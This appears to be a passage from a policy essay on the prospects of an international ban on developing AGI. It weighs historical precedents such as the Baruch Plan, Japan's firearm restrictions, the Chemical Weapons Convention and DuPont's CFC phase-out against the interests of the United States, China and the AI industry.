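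Early bans also have to remain effective as technology changes. Scharre and Lamberth advise basing them on a weapon's intended effect, as the laser ban does, and avoiding technical details that may soon be out of date. A compute threshold is the kind of detail they advise against, but inspectors can measure it.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, so no other country would have had to disarm to join a ban. American officials proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's facilities and materials needed to make bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he had added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

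The two superpowers disagreed about who should take the first risk. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as international control expanded (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*), and would guarantee to eliminate it only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). This would have left the Soviet Union facing an American monopoly for years. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards, which would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb.

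In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and the proposals went no further. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because he knew Truman would keep his.

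An AGI ban agreed today would avoid the argument about who disarms first. Neither the United States nor China would have to trust a rival that already had the weapon, as the Soviet Union would have had to in 1946. But the United States has a lead in models and far more chips, and a halt would tend to preserve both. In their review, Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. American officials may dislike a halt too, because it would stop them from turning their lead into AGI. Negotiators could reduce the imbalance by letting China acquire more chips for permitted work, but that would also shorten the time China needed to build AGI if it broke the agreement.

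Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. American forces were leaving Europe, and Washington wanted to keep the bomb as protection against the Soviet army. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. They add that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to discuss proposals that would normally have seemed naive; AI has not yet produced a shock on that scale.

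### Has someone already built AGI?

The claim that nobody would have to disarm depends on AGI not existing yet. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think it already does. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that large language models were already AGI, much as an early computer was a general-purpose computer despite its faults. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors said the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI was clear. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or expertise in everything, since no person has either.

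Most researchers set a more demanding standard for AGI, which no system has yet met. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, many people now expect AGI within a decade.

It may be hard to tell whether a model is AGI. In September 2026, for example, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model can therefore look below human level or equal to it, depending on the software around it. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus,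 a long-standing critic of language models, disputed that it was.

If governments decided that AGI already existed, a ban on possessing it would become a disarmament agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would work much as before, because its limits do not depend on whether a model counts as AGI. But the political case for it might weaken. Opponents could say that the world had survived the supposed danger, and supporters would have to explain that they were worried about the next systems.

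The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That test worked because other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion, whereas AGI might arrive unnoticed. An AGI agreement could instead exempt all models trained before a set date, as the draft does, so that nobody has to decide which of them were AGI. However, a dangerous model trained just before that date would remain legal.

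### Two leading states

Small groups find it easier to reach agreements and to keep them. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while ten have 45. Each member of a small group also knows that its cheating could end the arrangement. If each party independently has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, the chance of a year without violations is about 90% for two parties, 60% for ten and 21% for thirty.

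Japan's restriction of firearms is an extreme example of how a few decision-makers can limit even a useful weapon. In 1607 its new military government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, and it later paid them salaries whether or not they made guns. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, the government approved almost no orders but its own, and guns nearly disappeared from Japanese warfare for some 250 years. By contrast, Europe had many rival rulers, who soon adopted the crossbow even though popes condemned it in 1097 and 1139.

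Japan's example also shows that a country can fall behind when an outsider keeps developing the technology. When an American naval squadron arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal guns were more than 200 years old. They fired shot of six to eight pounds, while the American ships had 64-pounders.

Third countries have weakened agreements between great powers too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly because of missiles in North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the INF Treaty did not restrict China, and American strategists later raised the same concern. Agreements on long-range warheads lasted longer because the United States and Russia had so many more than anyone else, though Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that China's nuclear expansion could change this.

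Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last longer, but that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. That estimate is for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach AGI from there. Still, an agreement between the two countries would have to become global quickly.

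The American and Chinese governments could put great pressure on other countries, especially through the supply of AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once these two do, under threat of sanctions if necessary. That seems plausible for countries that depend on American or Chinese suppliers, but less certain for a nuclear-armed state that already had a stock of chips.

There are also many more possible violators than leaders. In 2023 a research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training it took nearly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times the limit in the draft. The United Arab Emirates would have broken the proposed agreement, even though Falcon was nowhere near AGI. As training becomes more efficient, more countries will be able to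 build dangerous systems with less compute than today's frontier models use.

Chinese and American companies have published model weights that help other countries catch up. The small number of leaders in AI will therefore help negotiators less with each year of delay.

The narrow gap between the United States and China could both help and hinder an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, so near-equality may be a better basis for a bargain than the American nuclear monopoly of 1946. But VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If one government expects to win and the other expects to overtake it, both may prefer to keep going. A very large lead would make pausing safer for the leading country but give the other more reason to think the pause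 unfair.

### What the industry would lose

A weapon that is banned early usually has few defenders, because no army has built its plans around it. The technology that leads to AGI already has wealthy defenders. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI data centres, and the total was 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic's revenue was above $65 billion a year (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026) and told Axios that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026).

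A ban would not remove all this income, because companies could keep selling existing models. They would also save the cost of training new ones. Chip makers might lose more, especially if the agreement capped production. But investors have paid for growth that depends partly on much better models. Without new models, the leading companies would also struggle more to stay ahead of cheap open ones, and the prices they charge might fall.

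The industry has already organised politically. In 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writing in August 2026 about the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Money does not guarantee success, however. Several large technology companies supported a ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

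The companies' interests also fit the American government's stated aims. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Trump has refused to slow development, and his administration wants to remove regulation it considers unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." A president intent on keeping that lead would have little reason to impose a halt that the companies opposed.

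Some people in the industry want to slow down. In summer 2026 AI company employees called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

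These statements make it harder for politicians to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of people who do not understand AI. They are also credible in one respect, because the people who made them could lose a great deal of money in a slowdown. But a slower race would still lead to AGI, so someone who supports a slowdown does not necessarily support a ban. A company head may also want a slowdown only if competitors accept it too, and the statements don't show what any of them would give up. The employees may have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because the leading companies could not quickly replace many of their technical staff.

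### Why chemical companies accepted limits

The chemical industry helped make the Chemical Weapons Convention work. American manufacturers advised negotiators, allowed trial inspections at their plants and helped write rules that protected trade secrets. They also lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997, partly because members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The industry estimated that these restrictions could cost it about $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. The companies made fertilisers, plastics and medicines, so they would lose almost no business from a ban on nerve gas.

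DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gave up a product it was already selling. CFCs were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and for years DuPont disputed the evidence that they damaged the ozone layer. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and the following year governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol. In 1988, after scientists published stronger evidence, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

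DuPont changed its position for commercial as well as scientific reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could develop substitutes it expected to sell at higher prices once governments restricted CFCs. It also preferred international limits to American ones that would have left foreign competitors free to continue. AI companies have the same reason to prefer an international rule, and governments could use that reason to gain their support.

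The rest of DuPont's bargain would be hard to repeat. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither has another product that could replace the income it expects from better models. Google and Microsoft, like other large companies, have other sources of income and could afford a halt more easily. An agreement that let everyone sell existing models while nobody paid to train new ones might appeal to a company that doubted AGI would be profitable, but it would appeal least to companies whose investors were counting on AGI.
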